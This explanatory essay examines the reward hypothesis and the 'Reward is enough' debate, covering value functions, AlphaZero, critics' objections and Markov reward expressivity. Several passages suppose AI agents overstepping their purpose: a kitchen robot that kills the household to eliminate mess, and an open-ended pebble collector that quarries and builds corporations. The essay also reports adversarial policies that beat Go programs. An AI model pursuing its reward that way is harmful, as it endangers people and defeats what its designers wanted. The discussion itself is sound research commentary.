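# Reward Is Enough versus Explicit Goals in Reinforcement Learning

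## Rewards, goals and learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a number, the reward, which measures progress towards what it should achieve, and it learns to act in ways that maximise the total reward. The method has produced programs that play chess and Go above human level, robots that handle objects, and language models that reason about mathematics. In 2021 the researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. The debate since then has been about how much a single number can do, and much of it depends on what people mean by a "goal".

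### The loop and its vocabulary

The agent and its environment interact in steps. At step $t$ the agent observes its situation and takes an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new observation, and the loop repeats. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, so it usually includes a robot's motors. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*), Sutton described intelligence as changing the actions in this stream of observations, actions and rewards to increase the rewards.

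The usual mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s, a, s')$ that assigns a number to each move. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. Similarly, a Markov reward depends only on the latest step. The agent normally has no access to the reward function itself and gets only the rewards for the moves it makes (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*).

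A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed; the notation gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The return, $G_t$, is the accumulated reward from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces a reward's weight with each step of delay. The value function, $v_\pi(s)$, is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The expectation averages over any randomness in the environment and the policy. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state.

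### A corridor of five cells

In a simple example, an agent is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that moving left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 brings a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other move brings 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

The best policy is to keep going right. From cell 4 the next move earns the reward, so cell 4 has value 1. From cell 3 the same reward comes one step later and counts for $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Cell 2 has value $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and cell 1 has value $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Cell 5 has value 0 because the run ends there. These values depend on the policy as well as the corridor. An agent that flips a coin at every step eventually reaches cell 5 but takes longer on average, so all four cells have lower values under its policy.

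| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Flip a coin at each step | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Always go left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that knows nothing about the reward function can find such numbers from experience. The classical technique is temporal-difference learning, whose simplest form Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, use for a simulated agent. The agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ for each state, and after a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $R$ it corrects the estimate:

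$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$$

Here $\alpha$ scales each correction. If every estimate starts at 0, $\alpha = 1$, and the agent walks repeatedly from cell 1 to cell 5, the first walk changes only $V(4)$, which becomes 1. The second walk raises $V(3)$ to 0.9, the third raises $V(2)$ to 0.81, and the fourth raises $V(1)$ to 0.729. Value spreads backwards from the reward by one cell per walk. Until the agent first reaches cell 5, every correction is zero and the agent learns nothing, which is a minor problem in a corridor but a serious one in a large world.

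The numbers matter less than the ranking of policies they produce. Doubling every reward doubles every value, but going right is still best. It is also still best if we replace the reward of 1 with a reward of −1 for every move and remove the discount, which gives cells 4, 3, 2 and 1 values of −1, −2, −3 and −4. Abel and Ho (2026) argue more generally in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They treat rewards as a kind of syntax, whose meaning lies in the preferences over behaviour that the rewards express.

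Still, a designer can easily change those preferences by accident. If the designer adds 0.5 to every reward in the original corridor, perhaps as encouragement, the agent does best by never entering cell 5. Pacing forever is worth $0.5/(1 - 0.9) = 5$, while stepping from cell 4 into cell 5 is worth 1.5. The discount also changes the goal from reaching cell 5 to reaching it soon. Without the discount, an agent in the original corridor could wander for a thousand moves before entering cell 5 and still receive the same total reward.

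### What "goal" means

The goal of the agent in the corridor can reasonably be described in at least three ways, and people on both sides of the dispute switch between them.

On one view, a reinforcement-learning agent's goal is to maximise expected return. Ady and colleagues trace this use of "goal" to Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, but point out that the book also uses the word for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. If "goal" means maximising return, every reinforcement-learning agent has a goal by definition, and two agents' goals differ only if their reward functions or discounts differ.

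Another answer is that the agent's goal is cell 5. Here a goal is a target state. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard formalism for such goals, the Goal-MDP, in which the designer marks one or more states as goals. A goal state can be absorbing, meaning the agent stays there once it arrives, and free of cost, while moves elsewhere carry a cost. The best policy then follows the path with the lowest total cost. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, observe that reinforcement-learning models often shift in practice from returns to target states, by treating highly rewarding states as end goals and high-value states as subgoals. This is harmless in the corridor, but it fails for a walking robot that earns reward in proportion to its forward motion, because no state completes the robot's task.

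The remaining answer is that the agent has no goal yet, because nobody has given it one. In this sense, a goal is a description of a desired outcome that the agent takes as an input and that someone can replace at any time. From here on, "stated goal" has this meaning. A policy that accepts such an input is a goal-conditioned policy; *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) writes it $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, where $g$ is the goal. In cell 4, an agent with this kind of policy goes right if $g = 5$ and left if $g = 2$. The agent from the original corridor doesn't take $g$ as an input, so redirecting it means changing the reward and letting it learn again.

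The forms of stated goal that Colas and colleagues list include target coordinates, images of the wanted scene, and sentences such as "find a red object or a wooden one". They define a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards what the description specifies. That function is a reward function. *Subjective functions* (2025) uses the simplest version, a reward of 1 when the agent is in state $g$ and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes stated goals can therefore still learn from reward, and the question "reward or goals?" is often about what the agent receives as input when it acts, since it learns from reward in either case.

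Descriptions also combine, which is a large part of their appeal. Abel and Ho give the example of adding "avoid injury" to "run the Boston marathon". A runner with both goals still trains, but lengthens the practice runs gradually. They warn that behaviours do not combine in the same way. Suppose that runs in the corridor continue after the agent enters cell 5, and that one policy heads for cell 1 while another heads for cell 5. Averaging the two gives an agent that flips a coin to choose its direction in every cell. An agent with the combined goal of visiting both ends would walk to one end and then to the other. In cell 3 its right move depends on where it has already been, so a policy that looks only at the current cell cannot reliably follow this route.

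Asking whether reward can express every goal requires a definition of "goal" that does not mention reward. Theorists mostly define goals as preferences. Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of the kinds of experience an agent might have. A rat in a maze, for example, ranks the routes by their chance of leading to food when it is hungry and to water when it is thirsty. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) similarly define goals as preferences over probability distributions on histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They also ask whether these preferences belong to the agent that does the maximising or to a designer who wants a separate agent to act on them. In most practical uses of reinforcement learning they belong to a designer, and the agent can end up pursuing a different goal from the one the designer had.

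### From the reward hypothesis to artificial intelligence

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which dates from 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...", where the signal is reward. The 2018 edition of the textbook repeats it almost word for word.

Nearly every word of Sutton's hypothesis commits him to something. "Scalar" means one number, so an agent that cares about both speed and safety must have some fixed way of trading one off against the other. "Cumulative" means that the total counts, so taking a small reward now can be a mistake if it reduces later rewards. "Expected" means that the agent is indifferent between a sure return of 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or nothing. Bowling and colleagues point out that "received" is ambiguous, because the agent might be able to work out the reward from its own observations, or an outside observer might have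 to supply it. "Well thought of" requires only that a suitable reward would reproduce the agent's purposes, so a squirrel can fit the hypothesis without adding up numbers in its head. Whether a reward can reproduce every purpose is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on which preferences one counts as goals.

The other half of the argument comes from John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence. McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers. The definition was already in circulation in the 1990s. McCarthy added that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees. Asked for a solid definition that doesn't refer to human intelligence, McCarthy answered "Not yet", because nobody could say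 in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. Sutton has adopted the definition with fewer reservations, giving it as the meaning of intelligence in an AIhub discussion of the 2021 proposal and telling Patel that without goals a system merely behaves.

If intelligence is the computational part of achieving goals, and every goal amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward, then a method that could learn to maximise any reward in any environment could achieve any achievable goal. Bowling and colleagues point out that solving reinforcement learning would then be sufficient for building AI, and add in a footnote that it may even be necessary. A system that achieved everything we mean by goals would, at least implicitly, be maximising expected cumulative reward, even if its builders did not intend it to.

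The inference is valid, but it depends on the reward hypothesis more than is obvious at first. McCarthy describes planning programs that start from facts about the world and "a statement of a goal", and a logical branch of AI that writes goals as sentences in a formal language. The reward hypothesis justifies moving from these stated goals to Sutton's goals, which are returns. Anyone who doubts the hypothesis can therefore keep McCarthy's definition and reject the conclusion.

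Even if both premises hold, the hypothesis implies only that each goal has a suitable reward, possibly a different one for each goal. The claim that pursuing a single reward would produce perception, language, planning and other abilities is a further proposal, the reward-is-enough hypothesis of 2021, which Bowling and colleagues explicitly distinguish from Sutton's older one. Knowing that a suitable reward exists also doesn't help anyone find it. Choosing a reward is easy for chess, where a win can be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. It is much harder for "keep the kitchen the way I like it", and the person giving the order may not be able to say in advance what the reward should depend on.

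The dispute therefore contains three claims, and a person can hold any of them without the other two:

1. Reward can express all goals. This is a claim about representation, which a proof can settle once someone has fixed what counts as a goal and what counts as a reward.
2. Pursuing one reward produces intelligence. This is a claim about what a learning agent would become in a rich enough environment. It could be true even if some goals escape every reward function, since the agent needs only the one reward it has.
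3. Reward is a good way to tell an agent what to do. This is a claim about people and engineering as much as about mathematics. It could be false even if a perfect reward existed for every wish, because the designer may write down the wrong one, or may want to change the agent's goal tomorrow without training it again.

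## The reward-is-enough hypothesis and the argument for it

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest statement of the claim that pursuing one reward produces intelligence. Four DeepMind researchers published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers have mostly studied abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence one at a time, with a separate objective for each, such as recognising objects, parsing sentences or finding the equilibrium of a game. Silver and colleagues suggest that maximising reward could replace all these objectives. They support this by argument, without new experiments or a theorem.

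### A hypothesis and a conjecture

The hypothesis is that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment", that is, as helping the agent maximise reward. Silver and colleagues argue that different rewards in different environments account for the different forms of intelligence found across species, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. They also argue that a single reward accounts for all of an individual animal's abilities.

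In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis, which concerns the abilities that appear when an agent pursues any one goal, from Sutton's older reward hypothesis. They also exclude a trivial way of making their hypothesis true. A designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by rewarding an agent whenever it identifies an object correctly. Their much stronger claim is that object recognition should appear even when the agent is rewarded for something else, such as eating or keeping a kitchen clean.

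The argument so far does not depend on how the agent acquired its behaviour, which could have come entirely from evolution or a programmer. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful reinforcement-learning agents will in practice develop sophisticated general intelligence by learning in complex environments. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They say that the conjecture, if correct, provides a complete path to artificial general intelligence.

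In a conversation transcribed in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the psychologist Stephen José Hanson said that "Reward Is Enough" should have explained how an agent builds internal models of the world. Sutton replied that the paper was about the problem, not solution methods: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He compared the difference to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of explanation, which separate what a system computes, and why, from the algorithm it uses. On this reading, an agent may contain any machinery, including models, memory and a planner, and "enough" means only that nobody has to specify a further objective for each part. The conjecture goes further, though, and predicts that certain solutions will work.

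### From a complex environment to an ability

The argument for the hypothesis is that an agent needs many abilities to do well in natural environments because they are so complex. Reward measures how well the agent does, so an agent that gets close to the maximum reward must have those abilities.

The paper's main example is a squirrel whose behaviour is assumed to maximise satiation, the opposite of hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by occasional human inspection, has to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where they go, follow conversation well enough to predict future mess, and persuade small children to make less of it. Silver and colleagues think that deriving an ability from such a reward explains more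 than giving the ability its own objective. A classifier tells crocodiles from logs because somebody chose that task, whereas an animal does so to avoid being eaten. The animal's abilities are also already integrated, because they all have to serve the same end.

The paper makes this argument in words, but symbols help to show what it needs. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the agent's machinery can carry out, and let $\Pi_A$ be the policies in that set that exhibit some ability $A$. The cost of lacking the ability is

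$$\Delta_A = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi \setminus \Pi_A} J(\pi)$$

If $\Delta_A$ is greater than zero, every agent whose return falls short of the best possible return by less than $\Delta_A$ has the ability. Suppose the best possible squirrel eats 100 nuts in a winter and the best squirrel that never bluffs eats 95, so $\Delta_A$ is 5 nuts. A squirrel that eats 97 must be bluffing, but one that eats 90 need not bluff, even though it may be doing very well by most standards.

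The set $\Pi$ of available policies also matters. Silver and colleagues stress that real agents have limited capacity and must act while the world keeps changing. For example, a lion keeps attacking while its prey decides what to do. If a brain is too small for bluffing, even perfect reward maximisation within its limits won't produce bluffing.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, observes that the kitchen robot could also get its reward more directly, by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents so that there is no more mess. If that policy scores best, tact with children has a $\Delta_A$ of zero. Glukhov concludes that a designer has to rule out such policies with constraints, and that writing them requires someone who already understands kitchens. This weakens the case for inferring a list of abilities from a reward as confidently as Silver and colleagues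 do. It weakens the claim that high reward takes intelligence less, since a robot would need considerable intelligence to overpower a household.

### How much the choice of reward matters

Silver and colleagues think general intelligence probably doesn't require a very carefully designed reward. For example, an agent might receive +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it may need to classify pebbles, find beaches, understand how tides move stones, and persuade people to help. Eventually it may need to quarry new pebbles, invent technology for collecting them, or build a corporation to do so. A squirrel that maximised survival time or minimised pain would likewise need to see, move and handle objects. Glukhov notes that the pebble collector resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine whose only aim is to make paperclips.

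The claim can't hold for every reward. If the reward is the same whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and none requires any ability. Maximizing the reward in the five-cell corridor requires only walking right. Maximizing the pebble reward requires more because the reward has no ceiling and the pebbles are scattered through a world full of obstacles and people who might be useful. If the reward stopped after ten pebbles, one trip to a beach would be enough to earn all of it. So the claim is plausible for open-ended rewards in rich environments, which is roughly how Silver and colleagues qualify it.

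Two rewards that require the same abilities can also differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. Silver and colleagues say that learning from a very long stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. A reward of +1 for each pebble provides such feedback. A single reward for owning a billion pebbles would require much the same abilities but give a beginner almost nothing to learn from. Even where the choice of reward hardly affects which abilities an agent develops, it still affects how the agent uses them. A pebble-collecting agent and a helpful kitchen robot might both be good at persuasion but use it for different purposes.

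### Perception, language and general intelligence

Most of the paper goes through abilities that seem hard to get from reward. Perception is a good test because by 2021 supervised learning, in which a system learns from correctly labelled examples, had been very successful at it. Silver and colleagues argue that an animal has no labels, and that its perception is closely linked to action. A person identifies the contents of a pocket by moving their fingers, and an animal uses energy and time when it turns its head to check for predators. The harm from mistaking a crocodile for a log also depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming. Reward can take account of all these factors, which a fixed test of classification accuracy leaves out.

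Using reward to train perception directly can make perception worse. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes imagines a camper called Ned who wakes to a scuttling sound, looks up and sees a huge spider running towards him. If Ned's brain then adjusts every connection that contributed to the bad experience, he becomes less keen on camping, as intended, but also less likely to look up at a scuttling sound or recognise a spider. Byrnes says that brains avoid this by training much of perception on prediction, without the main reward signal. A perfect maximiser would not have Ned's problem, since failing to notice spiders leads to worse surprises later, but a learner that corrects itself after each shock easily could.

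Silver and colleagues allow that an effective agent may learn from other signals, such as predictions of its next observation, as long as these help it get reward. Byrnes anticipates this reply and doesn't object to it, but he thinks "Reward Is Enough" gives a different impression. Sutton's remark about problems and solutions suggests that at least one of the four authors did mean this.

Silver and colleagues begin their account of language with its effects. An agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids harm, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog gets an object without walking over to it. Negotiating for food, or giving instructions for growing it, takes richer language. Silver and colleagues acknowledge the progress that systems had already made by predicting text, but doubt that prediction alone covers language with a purpose, such as a salesperson adapting a pitch, or language for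 events that no existing text covers, such as a new disease. Glukhov objects that literature, philosophy and religion bring no clear reward and can seriously harm their inventors. One could answer that they help to hold societies together, but Glukhov replies that explaining each activity separately brings back the specialised explanations that the hypothesis was supposed to replace.

Silver and colleagues explain social intelligence in a similar way. They take the viewpoint of one agent and treat everyone else as part of its environment, whereas game theorists often look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Their agent can do better than equilibrium play because it can exploit other agents' mistakes. In TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021), the neuroscientist and philosopher Patricia Churchland was inclined to call the paper a milestone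 but thought it left out attachment, which leads mammals and birds to risk their lives for their young. She suggested letting the reward cover "me-and-mine" and thought the hypothesis could easily accommodate the change.

In machine learning, generalisation often means carrying a solution from one task or data set to another. "Reward Is Enough" (2021) instead considers generalisation within a single long task. A fruit-eating animal may meet a new tree every day, get injured, or live through a drought, all within the same task. It has to use what it learned in past situations just to keep its reward up. This argument does not address how well agents cope when the task itself changes.

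Silver and colleagues extend this account to general intelligence, which is commonly defined as the ability to achieve many different goals in different contexts. Although this definition seems to call for many objectives, they treat the goals as subgoals of a single reward. For example, an animal forages, fights and flees, and each of these helps it avoid hunger or reproduce. In the AIhub conversation, Sutton gave Hanson the example of a person who wants a fancy car and a nice place to live but can't afford both and has to choose. Sutton sees this as a choice between strategies for getting one ultimate reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) develops the separate objection that a single number may not do justice to conflicting aims.

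The agent in this account pursues many goals, but it chooses them itself as means to its reward. Someone who wants it to pursue a particular goal on request has to reward it for following requests. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University lecture slides about the paper, proposes a different slogan, "Interaction + Goals are enough".

### AlphaZero and the other evidence

The main evidence comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Its reward in Go is 0 at every move until the last, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had great difficulty combining the solutions. AlphaZero learned them all by playing to win against itself. According to Silver and colleagues, the program discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead. In chess, the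 same algorithm learned about piece mobility and king safety.

Hanson wondered how such a simple reward could lead to anything subtle. Sutton answered in the AIhub conversation that the value function makes this possible. The program learns to predict the result, and it uses the rises and falls in its prediction to judge how it is doing long before the game ends.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They fitted simple linear models, called probes, to predict concepts such as king safety from the network's internal activity. For many concepts, the probes did better with this activity than with the raw description of the board, which indicates that the network was computing relevant information. Early in training, its value estimates depended mainly on material, the pieces each side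 has left, and king safety and mobility became important only later. Since the network was trained without human games, this is good evidence that pursuing one reward can produce knowledge that the reward does not specify. It does not show that the network uses the concepts as people do, because, as McGrath and colleagues say, probes measure correlation and not causation.

Silver and colleagues add two more examples. Agents that maximise their score in Atari video games learn aspects of object recognition, navigation and motor control. Robots rewarded for successful grips learn to separate one object from a pile, adjust a poor grip and track moving objects. Silver and colleagues say that all these examples are far narrower than the environments of natural intelligence but provide "some practical evidence".

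The data scientist Herbert Roitblat thinks AlphaZero shows even less than this. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, he lists what its designers supplied: the rules, turn-taking, a network that turns a board position into move probabilities, and a procedure for searching the tree of possible moves. AlphaZero never has to discover that it is playing a game, and Roitblat sees no evidence that it could learn Monopoly. A general intelligence would have to invent such representations for itself.

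The hypothesis can accommodate built-in knowledge. Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle, which must know how to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn, and they say that designers can build such knowledge into artificial agents. Built-in knowledge is a greater problem for the conjecture that a general learning method can produce general intelligence, because if people have to restructure each problem before the method works, much of the intelligence comes from them. AlphaZero needed little restructuring between Go and chess, but those games are far more similar to each other than to a task like cooking.

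### Prediction, imitation and evolution as rivals

Silver and colleagues reject prediction as an alternative to reward because it helps an agent understand its experience but doesn't determine what the agent should do. Supervised learning from human data does provide a basis for choosing actions, but it may limit a system to behaviour that people already know and exhibit, and it gives no way to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. They make a similar point about offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed body of past data. A large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that can act gets data about its current problem by trying things out.

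*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) compared AlphaZero's games with human games mathematically and found features in AlphaZero's play that the human games lack. A program that only copied people would have had no examples of these features. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated some of AlphaZero's concepts.

The case against prediction looks weaker now that language models are widely used. A model that predicts what a competent person would write next can also act, by writing it. Its rule for choosing actions is then to do what such a person would do, so the objection to prediction becomes the objection to imitation, which is that the model may have trouble going beyond what people have already done. Experiments can test whether it does. The original objection nearly followed from a definition, since defining intelligence as achieving goals already excludes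 a pure predictor.

Silver and colleagues argue that free-energy minimisation, the theory that organisms act to reduce surprise, can't be directed at a wide range of goals. It may therefore miss abilities that a particular goal requires, such as the tactics for checkmating an opponent. They treat evolution as a special case of their own hypothesis, in which reproductive success is the reward and mutation with selection is the method of maximising it. Artificial agents can have other rewards and other methods. In animals, evolution may explain the brain of a newborn, while trial and error guided by some internal reward explains how that brain develops into an adult's.

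Byrnes objects that the biological examples switch between evolution and learning within a lifetime. If evolution is the learner, the claim is trivial, because everyone agrees that selection for reproductive success produced perception and language. If the learner is one animal using its brain's dopamine signal during its lifetime, Byrnes thinks the claim is mostly false. Brains also rely on prediction, on circuits that the genes fix in advance, and on several reward signals. A young songbird, for example, needs one signal that rewards better singing and another, sent to a different part of its brain, that makes practice more rewarding the worse it sings. The paper would be clearer if it specified which process the squirrel example involves.

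### Vagueness and behaviourism

Roitblat's broader complaint in TechTalks is that the argument is circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and we measure that achievement by reward maximisation, then explaining intelligence by reward maximisation just renames it. Roitblat compares this to the student in Molière's play who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton nearly concedes the point in the AIhub conversation, saying that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

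The general statement has almost no empirical content, but the specific claims under it do. Whether bluffing gets a squirrel more nuts is a factual question, and nobody could have known from a definition that a program playing only to win would rediscover king safety.

Roitblat also doubts that every ability exists because it helps earn reward. The argument follows Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's criticism of evolutionary biologists who assumed that every trait is an adaptation. The spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice exist because the architect chose arches, though they look designed for their mosaics. An ability might likewise be a by-product. Someone who starts with a successful animal can always think of a reward that its abilities would serve, whatever the animal is like.

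Glukhov proposes two counterexamples. A typical innovator's expected reward is negligible or slightly negative, and many criminals would earn more from honest work. But both examples measure reward mainly in money and status, and Silver and colleagues never say that people maximise those. Sutton told Hanson that "we don't know what our rewards are" and that they probably include the satisfaction of understanding the world. This protects the hypothesis from Glukhov's counterexamples but strengthens Roitblat's complaint, since an unknown reward is compatible with almost any behaviour. Churchland's friendly amendment has the same effect, because parental sacrifice can't count against the hypothesis if the reward can expand to include one's children whenever parents behave selflessly.

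The hypothesis is easier to test on artificial agents, because people specify their rewards before training starts. If a trained agent had an ability that contributed nothing to its return, that would count against the claim that all abilities serve reward, although reward might still be enough to produce the others. The conjecture would be weakened if well-designed learners kept levelling off below general intelligence in environments that clearly require it. No single failure could refute it, however, because Silver and colleagues allow for undiscovered algorithms and set no limit on training time. Roitblat criticized this lack of a time limit in TechTalks, remarking that trial and error might be enough without time constraints, but that the same might be true of monkeys with typewriters.

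Glukhov's other main charge is that the hypothesis revives behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reward and punishment. States and actions correspond to the behaviourists' stimuli and responses, and reward corresponds to reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had already answered that their agents, unlike the behaviourists' subjects, can build and use internal states. Glukhov finds this answer inadequate because even B. F. Skinner, the leading radical behaviourist, did not deny that organisms have internal states. Skinner gave them a secondary role and sought to explain behaviour through the environment and the history of reinforcement, much as the 2021 paper does.

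In the AIhub conversation, Sutton admits he hasn't studied the old controversy over behaviourism carefully, but notes that reinforcement-learning researchers spend their time on what happens inside the agent. That is true of the field but less true of the paper, which deliberately leaves this out. The resemblance to behaviourism therefore matters mostly where "Reward Is Enough" explains natural behaviour by a reward that nobody has identified. Noam Chomsky criticised Skinner for this kind of explanation, because one can suppose that some earlier reward produced whatever a person says on seeing a painting. The criticism doesn't apply to AlphaZero, whose reward is known.

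### Whether a learner will find the ability

Even if maximising reward in an environment requires some ability, an agent may never learn to maximise reward. If all the food is in a locked store with a million possible combinations, the best policy is to enter the right one straight away, which requires knowing it. But the agent gets no reward until it finds the combination by chance, which takes about half a million attempts on average even if it never repeats one.

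A similar difficulty arises in less artificial environments. Silver and colleagues say that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its reward, it must ultimately acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly demands. That is a large assumption. A squirrel that bluffs badly may lose more nuts than one that doesn't bluff, and if so, a learner that improves by small steps will give up bluffing before it gets good at it.

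Roitblat argues in TechTalks that reward only selects among behaviours that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, doesn't learn to fly like a bat. This is right about the mouse's body, but it underrates selection's ability to produce new combinations of existing behaviours. Every move that AlphaZero plays was available to it from the start, and its new openings are new sequences of those moves. For the same reason, Glukhov's assertion that no agent trained on a single reward could invent an error-correcting code needs more support than it gets. Selection does require useful combinations to turn up during training, which depends on what the learner tries and which other agents it meets.

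*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The opponent loses even to amateurs, but it lures KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of stones be captured. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the technique and beat KataGo with it. AlphaZero may also be vulnerable, because the paper cites concurrent work in which a specially trained opponent won 65% of its games against an AlphaZero replica that searched 800 positions per move.

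A perfect player would protect such a group, so perfect play requires an ability that KataGo hadn't acquired after the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of training on one high-end chip. Silver and colleagues could answer that they expect agents to acquire only the abilities their environment repeatedly requires, and that KataGo trained against versions of itself, which presumably seldom set this trap. That answer is fair, but it means that what a learner acquires depends on the situations its own behaviour leads it into, not only on the rules of the game or the richness of the world.

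KataGo's developer added the missing situations to the training data, but this helped only partly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. KataGo still beats human professionals in ordinary games, but these results show that an agent can earn very high reward against familiar opponents and have a weakness that a person can learn to exploit.

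Language models provide evidence from a much wider domain than a board game, and more of it favours the conjecture. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model gets a reward when a rule-based check finds its final answer correct. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) cites studies in which this training led models to reason longer before answering and to solve substantially harder problems. The reward depends on the answer, so the longer reasoning arises because it helps, as Silver and colleagues would predict.

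But these models had already learned to predict enormous amounts of human text before they received any reward, so their success shows that reward can build on imitation, but not how much it could do alone. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that general intelligence requires reward from the pretraining stage onwards. It reports that the language models of the time did poorly on algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages, and attributes this to reasoning too closely tied to knowledge from their training data. A cleaner test of the 2021 conjecture would start an agent with no human text, in a world where other agents talk, and see whether it learned to talk because talking earned it reward.

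## Which goals a single reward can express

The claim that reward can express all goals can be tested mathematically. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some very simple tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Two of its seven authors, Precup and Singh, also co-wrote "Reward Is Enough". How far the theorem counts against the reward hypothesis depends largely on whether rewards must be Markov. A reward that can also depend on the past expresses many of the tasks that a Markov reward cannot, though not all.

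### Three ways to define a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only by choosing a reward function. They propose three ways to define a task without referring to reward.

The simplest kind of task specifies which policies are acceptable. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest expected return from the starting state and every other policy gets less. Under a looser version, acceptable policies can have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

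Alice can also rank the policies to treat some failures as worse than others. In a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't distinguish an agent that never leaves the start from one that walks into the fire. Or she can rank trajectories, which here are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. This suits a request such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point within twenty". Both kinds of ranking can leave some pairs uncompared.

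The theorem is that for each kind of task there is at least one combination of environment and task that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho restate it more strongly, as the claim that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. That can't be right, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

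Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any single deterministic policy can trivially be made optimal by a Markov reward, such as one that gives 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. This is little help to a designer who doesn't already know what the agent should do. Skalse and Abate also think that making the right policy optimal is not enough. Agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so a reward should rank the imperfect policies correctly too.

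### Lunch and dinner

A task with only two states can be impossible to express with a single reward. Suppose an agent plans meals for someone who eats lunch and dinner every day, and it can serve fish or pasta at each. The two states are lunch and dinner, which alternate whatever the agent does. The person wants the two meals to differ but doesn't mind which dish comes when. Two of the four possible policies are therefore acceptable: fish at lunch and pasta at dinner, or the reverse.

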